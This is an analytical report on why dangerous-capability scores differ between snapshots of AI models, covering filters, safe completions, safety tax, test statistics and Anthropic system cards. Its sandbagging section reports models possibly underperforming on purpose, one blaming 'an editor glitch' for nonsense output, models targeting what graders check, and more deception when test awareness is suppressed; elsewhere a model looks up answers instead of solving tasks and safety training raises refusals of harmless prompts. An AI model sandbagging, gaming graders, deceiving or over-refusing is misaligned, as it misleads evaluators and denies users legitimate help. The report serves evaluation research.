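| Test | Opus 4.7, filters off | Opus 4.8, filters off | Opus 4.7, filters on | Opus 4.8, filters on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known software flaws | 73.1% | 78.8% | 7.1% | 1.0% |
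| Firefox: full working exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Firefox: at least partial success | 35.2% | 68.8% | 0% | 0% |

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, and each model had one attempt at each. The Firefox test consists of 250 attempts to turn a browser crash, which Mozilla has since fixed, into a working exploit. Opus 4.8 also did better without filters on a third test, which involves attacking the V8 JavaScript engine, scoring 5.0 out of 16 without them and 3.5 with them. On a fourth test, which asks a model to find an unknown flaw without hints, its scores with and without filters were about equal.

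Opus 4.8 scored almost 6 points higher than the older model on CyberGym with filters off, but 6 points lower with filters on, because the filters blocked more of its work than the older model's. A reader who saw only the filtered scores would conclude that the newer model was less capable at hacking.

Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are separate releases, so the differences between them reflect everything Anthropic changed. But the 78.8% and 1.0% scores both come from Opus 4.8, so the drop shows how far a developer can lower a score without changing the model's ability.

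### Partial help

Counting refusals is no longer enough to correct a score, because some models now answer dangerous questions in general terms. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. Earlier models such as o3 had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend, so their answers were sensitive to wording. When the researchers asked o3 for technical details of igniting fireworks from a distance, it gave full specifications if the request was neutrally worded but refused a blunter request for the same information. GPT-5 responded to the neutral request by withholding the figures and pointing to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

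OpenAI's method begins with examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both factors run from 0 to 1. The helpfulness score counts indirect help, such as a safe alternative, as well as direct answers. A complete recipe for something dangerous might earn 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might earn 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, and an informative overview without the dangerous details 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. (The scores are invented.) Training with this reward moves the model away from both the recipe and the bare refusal.

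Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two were about equally safe, but the version with the new safety training gave safe answers that scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. For the released models, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe biology answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This is weaker evidence about the effect of safety training because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

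None of these figures is a score on a dangerous-capability test, but the likely effect on one is easy to work out. Let v be the share of tasks on which the model gives a vague answer and q the fraction of full credit that a vague answer earns when the model could have given a complete one. The score becomes

S = A(1 − r − v + qv)

Suppose a model can do half the tasks (A = 0.50), but it refuses 5% of all tasks and answers another 40% vaguely, and vague answers earn a quarter of the credit. Its measured score is then S = 0.50 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.40 + 0.10) = 0.325. A tester who corrected only for the refusals would divide by 0.95 and get 0.34, still far below 0.50.

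How much vague answers lower the score depends on the grading. A vague answer earns almost nothing under a rubric that requires exact quantities and conditions, but it may earn most of the marks under a lenient one. Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem because a letter can't be vague. Open-ended biology tests are therefore the most affected, and the model can appear cooperative throughout the transcripts.

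### When safety training does real damage

Safety training changes the same weights that hold a model's other skills, so it can also weaken skills unrelated to danger. Researchers call this loss the safety tax. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured it on s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model built from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained the model for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two sets. DirectRefusal examples contain a short, fixed line of reasoning followed by a refusal, while SafeChain examples contain long reasoning before the answer. They measured reasoning ability as the average score on a mathematics competition, a broader mathematics test and graduate-level science questions.

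| Version | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points, more than reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered the score by 7 points and removed about half of the harmful answers.

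The drop in scores varied by model. On the science questions, training on SafeChain lowered the score of a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by only 1 point, perhaps because the SafeChain examples came from a DeepSeek model and resembled the distilled model's own writing. A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points after training on SafeChain and became no safer.

It isn't clear how much of the 31-point drop reflects lost ability. The DirectRefusal examples may have taught the model to stop thinking early, in which case it might recover much of its score if made to reason at length again. Forcing both versions to reason for equally long would help settle this, but the published comparison did not include that test. Either way, the model performs worse in normal use.

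Safety training does not have to weaken a model's reasoning. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that restricting safety training to a small, low-rank change in the weights made a model as safe as full retraining did and kept its reasoning close to the original's. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another approach, freezing the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites work in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and reasoning ability. That finding is hard to reconcile with the DirectRefusal result, so the length of the examples probably isn't the whole explanation.

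The newest of these experiments, from November 2026, found almost no loss on average. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained on safety problems and ordinary reasoning problems together. At each step, they calculated the direction in which to move the weights for safety, g_s, and the direction for reasoning, g_r. If the two conflicted, meaning that their dot product g_s · g_r was negative, they removed the conflicting part of the safety step:

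corrected g_s = g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

With only two weights, the reasoning direction might be (1, 0) and the safety direction (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1, so the corrected safety direction is (0, 1), which still improves safety and no longer pushes against reasoning. The guarantee is only approximate because it assumes each step has a linear effect, while real steps also have smaller nonlinear effects.

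Sun and colleagues applied the method to three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and averaged their scores on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. The average went from 45.9% to 47.4% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 64.8% for the 7-billion model, and from 73.4% to 73.8% for the 14-billion model. Other methods did worse on the same models. Alpha-Align, which also uses reinforcement learning, lowered the largest model's average by 9 points.

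Those averages include some losses. The 7-billion-parameter model fell by 6 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.6% to 85.3% on the knowledge test MMLU. One of the five tests is a mathematics competition with 30 problems, so a single extra solution raises the score by 3.3 points. The models also continued to train on mathematics and code during the safety training. The result therefore shows that a developer can combine the two kinds of training without a net loss, but not that safety training alone would avoid one. When the researchers left out the ordinary reasoning problems, the 7-billion-parameter model did worse in both mathematics and programming.

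Large developers also mix many kinds of training, so the small losses in *SAVeR²* are probably a better guide to their models than the 31-point loss from DirectRefusal. The large losses came from applying narrow safety training by itself, as a final step, to a model that had finished learning to reason. A developer that hurriedly added safety training just before release could cause a similar loss, and the earlier snapshot would then overstate what the shipped model can do.

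Safety training can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues' method raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones from about 5% to 48%. Adding examples of harmless prompts lowered the rate to 22%. On a test made of legitimate but alarming-looking biology questions, evaluators could easily mistake such refusals for lost knowledge.

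### Awareness of a test is not proof of holding back

A model that recognised a dangerous-capability test might have a reason to fail it, because a high score can lead the developer to add restrictions. Deliberate underperformance of this kind is called sandbagging. Recognising that a test is under way, known as evaluation awareness, makes strategic sandbagging possible but does not imply it, since the model could instead try harder, as students usually do in exams.

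Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and for Opus 4.5 it treated evaluation awareness as a separate question. For Opus 4.8, it sampled 780 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests. Of these, 240 came from AI research tests of the final model, 500 from biology tests of a helpful-only version, and 40 from a task on predicting how viral shells assemble. Claude Mythos Preview rated each transcript for refusals, deliberate mistakes and low effort. A researcher then read every transcript whose rating passed a low threshold.

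Only five did, all from one biology task. In four of them, the helpful-only model struggled with conflicting instructions. In the fifth, it wrote a file of repeated nonsense, blamed "an editor glitch" and then did the task correctly. Anthropic found no clear sign of deliberate sandbagging in any transcript.

Finding no visible sandbagging in 780 transcripts limits how common it could be. If the transcripts were independent and the check never missed a case, a true rate above about 0.4% would have produced at least one case at least 95% of the time. For the viral-shell task alone, which had 40 transcripts, the limit is about 7%.

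The check can miss cases because a model that gives a wrong answer on purpose might not write down why. Most of the biology transcripts also came from the helpful-only version, so they support the biology scores Anthropic reported from that version but don't show whether the shipped model would hold back on the same tests.

In separate work on evaluation awareness, Anthropic researchers identified directions in the internal activity of an earlier Opus 4.8 snapshot that were associated with being tested or monitored. They compared the simulated coding sessions Anthropic uses to audit behaviour with real sessions from its own staff. Even the most realistic simulations, which were modelled on real sessions, tended to activate these directions more strongly than the real sessions did. Only about 30% of these simulations activated them no more strongly than the median real session.

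The researchers then suppressed the directions in 200 audit scenarios. The model mentioned being tested less often and behaved somewhat worse, with more deception and more cooperation with misuse. This suggests awareness of a test makes the model behave better. But suppressing unrelated directions also made it behave worse, usually by less, and the suppression lowered the quality of its output. These audits measured conduct, such as honesty and cooperation with misuse, so they don't directly show whether awareness lowered a score for biology or hacking.

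The same technique would be hard to apply to a capability test. If awareness were holding the score down, suppressing it should raise the score, but the suppression also damages the model's output, which lowers the score. A clear rise would be strong evidence of sandbagging. Without one, the result could mean either that there was no sandbagging or that the damage offset the gain from suppressing awareness.

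There are also signs that awareness of grading can push scores up. During reinforcement learning, early snapshots of Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated in their written reasoning about what a grader would check, even when nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic saw no clear instances of this in the final model's reasoning. But when it decoded the model's internal activity during training, it found signs of unprompted, unspoken awareness of grading in about 5% of sampled episodes, though it does not fully trust the method. In one of the five flagged transcripts, the helpful-only model similarly decided to do well on the part of the task that would be easiest to check. A model that does this on a capability test is trying to look better than it is, so its score is more likely to overstate its ability than understate it.

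### Telling the causes apart

A good experiment starts with two copies of the same snapshot. One copy receives safety training, and the other receives an equal amount of further training without it, so that testers don't mistake the effects of ordinary late training for those of safety training. Testers then switch off the product filters and give both copies dangerous tasks and harmless tasks that need the same skills. For instance, planning how to fix a failed experiment can require much the same knowledge whether the virus involved is harmless or dangerous. Finally, the developer makes a helpful-only version of the safety-trained copy and tests it on the same dangerous tasks.

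The table shows what to expect from the safety-trained copy if a single cause is at work.

| Cause | Harmless tasks | Dangerous tasks | Dangerous tasks, helpful-only version | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | About the same | Lower | Score recovers | Open refusals |
| Partial help | About the same | Lower | Score recovers | Cooperative answers without key details |
| Sandbagging | About the same, if the model singles out dangerous tests | Lower | May stay low | Errors or low effort on tasks within the model's ability |
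| Lost ability | Lower | Lower | Mostly stays low | Genuine mistakes |

The harmless tasks are the most useful for detecting lost ability. If the safety-trained copy's score falls by 10 points on both the harmless and the dangerous tasks, the model has probably become worse, but if it falls only on the dangerous tasks, the ability is probably still there. Testers can then separate refusals from partial help by reading the answers or by asking for the same facts in multiple-choice form.

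Sandbagging is the hardest to identify, because a deliberate mistake can look identical to an honest one. The most useful clue is inconsistency. If a model repeatedly solves a problem in what looks like ordinary work but fails the same problem in an obvious test, it is probably sandbagging. A sandbagging model may also regain the ability unusually fast when trained further on correct solutions.

Testers also have to check the grading. On the biology task that produced all five flagged transcripts, an automatic script gave Opus 4.8 credit for seven of ten cases and gave Mythos Preview, generally the stronger model in biology, credit for none. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview scored zero mainly because the script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach.

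## How large must a difference between two snapshots be to mean anything?

On a 33-question test, two independent scores near 50% must differ by about 24 percentage points, or eight questions, before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Late training and safety training often change scores by 5 to 10 points, and a test of that size will usually miss changes that small. Asking both snapshots the same questions, many times each, can lower the smallest detectable difference to about 6 points in a favourable case.

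### Luck on a 33-question test

In 2025, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4's answers to 33 questions about biological weapons with those of experts. The model beat the experts on 17, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten them on 18.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. A model has some true success rate p on the whole pool, and its score on n questions will typically miss that rate by about one standard error:

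SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.5 and n = 33, the standard error is 8.7 points. The difference between two independent scores includes the random error in both, so its standard error is √(8.7² + 8.7²) = 12.3 points. At the usual 5% level, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 24 points here. The two Claude models were 3 points apart, so the test gives no reason to think that either had more knowledge than the other.

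The test is much better at ruling out danger than at ranking models. Anthropic set its cut-off at 27 of 33, or 82%. For tests with few questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval, a range of plausible true rates that stays accurate at that size. For a score of 17 of 33, the interval runs from 35% to 67%, well below the cut-off.

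To plan a comparison, testers choose the smallest difference d they want to detect and the chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance at the 5% level, each snapshot needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / d²

questions. For a 10-point difference around 50%, that is about 390 per snapshot. With 33 questions, the chance of detecting a true 10-point difference is only about 13%.

Related questions add to the uncertainty in a score. If a test asks five questions about one virus, a model that knows the virus well may get all five right, so those questions carry less information than five unrelated ones. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

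### Using the same questions for both snapshots

If both snapshots answer the same questions, an unusually easy set raises both scores and partly cancels out of the difference. Miller's formula for this paired comparison is

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂)

where ρ is the correlation between the two snapshots' results, question by question. It is 0 if success by one says nothing about the other and 1 if they always succeed and fail together.

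| Correlation ρ | Standard error of the difference, 33 questions | Questions needed to detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3 points | about 390 |
| 0.5 | 8.7 points | about 200 |
| 0.8 | 5.5 points | about 80 |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analyzed more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most tests, the standard error of the paired difference was close to that of a single model's score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' scores.

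In a paired comparison, only the questions on which the snapshots disagree count towards the difference. On a 33-question test, a later snapshot that gained six questions and lost none would just reach significance, since a split that one-sided happens by luck about 3% of the time. Gaining five and losing none would not be enough. Outsiders can do this calculation only if the developer publishes results for each question.

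Snapshots from one training run should be very alike, but a model's inconsistency from one attempt to the next limits the correlation between their answers. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, as in Miller's illustration, this inconsistency accounts for two-thirds of the variance in single answers. Even testing one snapshot twice on the same 33 questions would then give a difference in scores with a standard error of 10 points. Averaging ten answers per question in each test would reduce that to 3.2 points.

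According to Wang, two typical models must differ by 11 points on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, to be distinguishable in an unpaired comparison. The threshold falls to 8 points in a paired comparison, and to 2–4 if testers also average many answers to each question. Averaging more answers can't make up for a narrow choice of questions. If the later snapshot improved at bacteriology and the test covers only viruses, the test will miss the improvement however many answers testers collect.

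### Agents vary from run to run

Repeated runs matter especially for agents, because a small early choice can decide the outcome of a long task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of 12 set-ups ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, for 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same set-up were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's word choice, to zero did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then the agent searched a single file in one run and failed, while in the other it searched the whole directory and succeeded.

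The typical standard deviation between runs on 500 tasks was 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that testers would then need about nine runs of each version to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. On 33 tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation would be √(500/33) ≈ 3.9 times larger, or nearly 6 points per run.

Results on small tests can vary widely between runs of the same model. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one model on 32 items, in which 15 items always passed, one always failed, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports two tests of the same model, in which most scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points but the score on a 50-task test differed by about 11.

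Some dangerous-capability tests consist of only a few very long tasks, so a developer may have only one or two attempts to judge from. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Runs of the same combination varied more than the combinations' averages differed. In comparisons based on three runs of each, the weaker combination came out ahead 28–44% of the time, and telling the agents apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

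### Taking the highest score

A developer that tests several snapshots may report the highest score, as Anthropic has done on some tests. That score tends to be too high because luck helps decide which snapshot scores highest, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

If five snapshots are equally able and their errors are independent, the highest score lies on average 1.16 standard errors above the truth. On the 33-question test, that is 10 points. Shared questions shrink the error, because an easy set lifts all five scores together:

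expected overstatement = 1.16 × SE × √(1 − ρ)

This gives 7 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 4.5 points at 0.8. The multiplier rises slowly with the number of snapshots, to 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) approximates the multiplier as √(2 ln N) for N identical versions of a model. This is accurate only for very large N and gives 1.79 for five.

The overstatement is largest when the snapshots are equally able. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula in which the overstatement shrinks as real differences account for more of the variation between candidates. If real differences accounted for half the variance in the five scores, the highest score would exceed that snapshot's true rate by about 7 points instead of 10.

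This upward error makes a single rule-out decision more cautious. Suppose the true success rate of all five snapshots is exactly at the cut-off. A single score would fall below the cut-off, and wrongly clear the model, about half the time. All five would fall below it only 3% of the time if their errors were independent, and 17% of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. However, using the highest score also causes more false alarms. If the snapshots were truly 10 points below the cut-off, a single score would reach it about one time in eight, but the highest of five independent scores would reach it about half the time.

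The protection is only against bad luck, and it is only partial. If the questions are unusually hard for this family of models, all five scores will be too low. And if later training adds 15 points of ability, an upward error of 7 points will still leave the estimate 8 points too low.

Comparing the highest of several scores with a single score from another model is misleading. If a developer tested last year's model once and takes the best score from five snapshots of an equally able new model, the new one will appear up to 10 points better. The same mistake can create a false gap between early snapshots and the shipped model. If the highest of five early scores is 60% and the shipped model scores 50% on its only test, safety training may seem to have lowered the score by 10 points even though the model's ability hasn't changed.

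The error can also go in the opposite direction, because developers sometimes choose which snapshot to ship by its test score. Scores vary even between neighbouring snapshots. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found a range of 1.7 points on a science test across the last 30 snapshots of small models. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes two training runs in which snapshots scored from 14 out of 19 upwards on a quick test, and GitHub shipped a snapshot with the highest score from each run. Choosing this way is reasonable, but the chosen snapshot's score on that test is probably too high, which makes other snapshots look weaker than they are.

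*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on reinforcement learning, describes choosing between snapshots of a search agent using about 36 questions per subject. In a retest with 500 questions per subject, the best snapshot's scores on two sets of trivia and search questions fell from 66.7% to 55.6% and from 41.7% to 35.0%, and some neighbouring snapshots changed places in the ranking.

Luck inflates the leading score less on large tests. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that luck added 0.9 points to the leading score among 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, and between 0.09 and 3.86 points to the leading scores on 14 tests. The simplest remedy is to test the winner again and report only the new result. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) did this for three winning versions of the software around a model, and their scores fell from 0.316 to 0.282,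 from 0.327 to 0.288, and from 0.323 to 0.305.

### Ceilings

Two snapshots that both score close to 100% will look nearly equal even if one is much more able. Suppose both reliably answer 30 of 33 questions, and later training raises the success rate on the three hardest from 10% to 50%. The expected score rises from 30.3 to 31.5 questions, less than 4 percentage points, although the model has become five times as likely to solve each of those three.

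The standard-error formula also fails at a perfect score. Bowyer and colleagues point out that it gives an error of zero at 33 out of 33, but the Wilson interval extends as low as 90%. Two snapshots that fail every task may also be very different distances from their first success. More questions of the same difficulty would narrow the interval, but only harder ones (or easier ones, if the snapshots fail every task) would separate the snapshots well.

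A test's practical ceiling can be well below 100%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs, are broken. If no model could pass the broken tasks, even a perfect model would score about 70%.

Anthropic also calls a test "saturated" when models have passed the level that matters for its decision. It said this of a virology test on which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts' average of 22.1%. Such a test can still show whether a later snapshot improved, because scores have plenty of room to rise.

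### Changes in grading, prompts and tools

Standard errors account for chance variation but not for changes in how testers ran or graded the test. Anthropic considered its 33-question weapons test unreliable because people graded the answers. Random disagreement between graders increases the standard error, while a stricter panel for the second snapshot makes capability appear to fall, which extra questions won't correct. The best protection is for the same graders to grade both sets of answers, mixed together and without labels showing which snapshot each came from.

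Automatic graders also vary. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), researchers had an AI judge grade the same transcripts three times, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.95 points. When they reran the agents, the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.2 points, so the grading contributed about as much variation as the agents did.

Changes to an agent's working environment can affect its score more than training does. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, found that Claude Opus 4.8 often looked up existing fixes on SWE-Bench Pro instead of working them out. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the projects' version history, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If a developer had closed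 those loopholes after testing an early snapshot but before testing the shipped model, the early score would have seemed to overstate the shipped model's ability by 14 points.

Even the set of tasks can change. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure trouble. A model that scored 70% on those 477 could score anywhere from 67% to 71% on all 500.

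Testers can lose track of such changes in their own work. *What Broke & Why* gives two averages for the same search agent, 30.8% and 23.1%, both from tests with 500 questions per subject. The authors list possible causes, including differences in question files, tool descriptions and methods of extracting answers, but have not found which was responsible.

One way to detect this is to test the same snapshot twice, a check used in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The developer should run the second test when it tests the shipped model, using the same prompts, tools and graders. If the old snapshot's score has also risen by 8 points, the test has probably changed. If the score hasn't changed, the comparison is sounder, though a small difference on a small test still doesn't show that the two versions are equally capable.

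## What do Anthropic's system cards show about snapshots of the same model?

In Anthropic's system cards, some snapshots score higher than the final model and others score lower, sometimes for the same model. The final version of Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher than its helpful-only versions on one virology test, but lower than an earlier snapshot on a task of training a simulated robot to walk. Nearly all of the published comparisons show which version scored higher, but not by how much. Anthropic generally tests several versions of a major model, so it has many more of these scores than it has published.

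### Which versions Anthropic tests and which scores it publishes

Anthropic began testing models throughout training with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. According to the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the company wanted to follow how dangerous capabilities developed and to adapt its tests early to the model's new "extended thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Anthropic tested six versions: an early snapshot with minimal fine-tuning, two helpful-only versions, two release candidates and the final model. It ran most tests on all six but tested the later versions more thoroughly because they were more likely to resemble the release.

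The executives and directors who oversaw the choice of safeguards saw the highest score that any version of the model had achieved, while the public mostly saw the final model's scores. Anthropic has since made several changes to its rule for what it publishes.

| Model | Versions tested | Results used for the safety decision | Biology scores in the public card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | Six, from early snapshot to final model | Highest score by any version | Final model's, with exceptions |
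| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Several safety-trained, several helpful-only, final candidates | Scores of all versions | Final model's, with exceptions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Same kinds | Scores of all versions | Higher of the final model's and those of a helpful-only version trained from it |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Same kinds | Scores of all versions | Highest by any version |
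| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Several snapshots, including helpful-only | Release candidates' results and trends during training | Final model's, with safeguards, unless stated otherwise |

For Claude Opus 4.6, which came out between the last two models in the table, Anthropic again tested safety-trained, helpful-only and final versions.

These changes make it risky to compare models across cards. For example, Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Opus 4.1 explains that this incremental update to Opus 4 was too small to require new dangerous-capability tests, so Anthropic voluntarily ran automated tests but no others. Opus 4.1 scored lower than Opus 4 on a virology test. Anthropic later explained in the Sonnet 4.5 card that it had not used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.1 on that test, so the lower score doesn't show that the update weakened the model's virology.

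By the time of Opus 4.8, Anthropic was again publishing the final snapshot's results by default, this time with safeguards included. It still tested several snapshots for the safety decision. A change to its safety policy had also made the exact score less important. If a model passes a capability threshold but Anthropic judges its safeguards sufficient, the company may analyse the threshold in less detail.

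The default has exceptions, mainly in biology. Anthropic ran many of Opus 4.8's biology tests on a helpful-only version and, later in 2026, ran several of Mythos 5.1's on an earlier helpful-only snapshot.

### The published comparisons

The table lists the comparisons between versions of the same model in the cards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5. It includes two cases where Anthropic did not test both versions but stated or implied which would do better.

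| Model | Test | Versions compared | Higher score | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | All automated tests | Final model and the snapshot used in human trials | Neither clearly | None |
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | First virology test | Final and helpful-only | Final | None (final versions scored 0.83 and 0.55) |
| Sonnet 4 | Part of the second virology test | Main model and helpful-only | Helpful-only, by implication | None (combined score 0.635) |
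| Sonnet 4 | Uplift trial | Earlier snapshot and final | Final expected to be higher, but not tested | None (1.70 times the control score with the earlier snapshot) |
| Sonnet 4 | Training a simulated robot to walk | Earlier snapshot and final | Earlier snapshot | About 0.65 (1 against 0.35) |
| Opus 4.1 | Second virology test | Safety-trained and helpful-only | Helpful-only expected to be higher, but not tested | None |
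| Sonnet 4.5 | Designing DNA that evades screening | Final and helpful-only | Helpful-only | None |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Six short computational biology tasks | Final and helpful-only | Helpful-only | None |
| Opus 4.5 | Automated biology tests | Released model and an earlier helpful-only snapshot | Neither ("equivalently") | None |

The robot task is the only one with a figure for both versions.

### Two virology tests with different results

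The two virology tests in the Claude 4 card are similar but involve different pathogens. In each, an agent has to work through the steps of acquiring the pathogen, including sequence design and laboratory protocols. Anthropic treats a score below 50% as ruling out the level of danger that calls for its stricter safeguards, and a score above 80% as a sign that a model has reached that level.

On the first test, the final versions of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both scored higher than the helpful-only versions. Anthropic published the best of five attempts, which was 0.83 for Opus 4 and 0.55 for Sonnet 4. Testing the helpful-only versions alone would have understated both models' capabilities.

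The unreported sizes of the gaps between the helpful-only and final versions matter because both final models scored close to a cut-off. If the helpful-only version of Sonnet 4 scored more than 5 percentage points lower than the final one, it fell below 50% and would have passed as safe on this test. If the helpful-only version of Opus 4 scored more than 3 points lower, it fell below the 80% cut-off that the final model exceeded.

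Anthropic doesn't explain why the helpful-only versions did worse. They may have branched off before the end of training and missed some late practice with tools. The training that removed their refusals may also have made them less capable, as Dombrowski and colleagues found with one of their techniques. Or the final versions may have had luckier attempts. Whatever the cause, refusals can't have lowered the final versions' scores much on this test, because those versions still scored higher.

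On the second test, the main Sonnet 4 model refused part of the task, so Anthropic used a helpful-only version for that part. The main model probably refused it consistently, because the score counts a success in any of five attempts and an occasional refusal would have left other chances.

The published 0.635 for Sonnet 4 therefore combines results from more than one version of the model. Anthropic describes the second-test scores for both Claude 4 models as a "performance ceiling" across snapshots. The helpful-only version must have been more useful than the main model on the refused part, but the card gives no separate score for either version.

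A helpful-only version of Sonnet 4 scored lower than the final model on one virology test and was used in its place on the other. Even within biology, a tester can't assume that a helpful-only version will score higher.

### An uplift trial with a weaker snapshot

Sonnet 4 also went through an uplift trial, in which groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group, which had only ordinary internet access, scored 25% on average. Those who also had Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those who had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reports these results as 1.70 and 2.53 times the control score.

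The Sonnet 4 group used an earlier snapshot that Anthropic calls "likely less capable" than the final model, so the trial probably understated how much the released model would have helped. Anthropic planned further testing but didn't expect the results to change its decision to release Sonnet 4 under its ordinary safeguards.

That expectation looks reasonable. The Sonnet 4 group would have had to average 70% to reach 2.8 times the control score, the most Anthropic would accept. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was close enough that Anthropic could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards, even though it was below that limit. For Sonnet 4 to match Opus 4's ratio, the final snapshot would have had to add 21 points to the group's average. If it had added 10, the ratio would have been about 2.1.

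A change in grading had a larger effect than the difference between two generations of model. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card reported an uplift of about 2.1 times for that model. Deloitte, the consultancy that graded the plans, later updated its rubric, and the Claude 4 card lists the same model's uplift as 1.53 times. Under the newer rubric, Sonnet 4 was slightly more helpful, at 1.70 times. Comparing that figure with the original 2.1 would wrongly suggest that Sonnet 4 was less helpful than its predecessor.

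### The one gap with a number

In the robot task, part of a set of tests of AI research skill, the model has to write and tune a reinforcement learning program that teaches a simulated four-legged robot to move, within a limited training budget. A score of 1 matches the threshold Anthropic set based on experts' results. The final Sonnet 4 scored 0.35 at best, but an earlier snapshot scored right at the threshold. Testing that snapshot would have overstated the shipped model's best score by about 0.65.

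Both figures appear to be best results, which depend heavily on luck. Opus 4 had one run at 1.25 but generally stayed well below the threshold. When Anthropic published Opus 4's best score again four months later, for comparison with Sonnet 4.5, it was 0.769. The figure for the same released model had dropped by 0.48 between cards, with no new snapshot to explain it. Sonnet 4's 0.65 gap is larger, but not by enough to show that training made the model worse at the task.

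Other scores for released models also changed between the two cards. Opus 4's score on the second virology test went from 0.720 to 0.75. On a second set of AI research tasks, Sonnet 4 went from 0.365 to 0.403. Anthropic doesn't explain these changes, which could come from reruns, new prompts or a different choice of version. So a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 between two snapshots on these tests would be weak evidence that the model had changed.

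Anthropic's summary of Sonnet 4 gives the model's score on the robot task as "~1, i.e. at threshold", which is the earlier snapshot's result. The final model's score of 0.35 appears only in the detailed results. The summary also gives a pass rate of 52.96% on the basic tests of a compiler-writing task, while the detailed results give 50.00%. Anthropic may again have reported the best snapshot in the summary and the final one in the details, though it doesn't say so.

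### What the Sonnet 4.5 comparisons isolate

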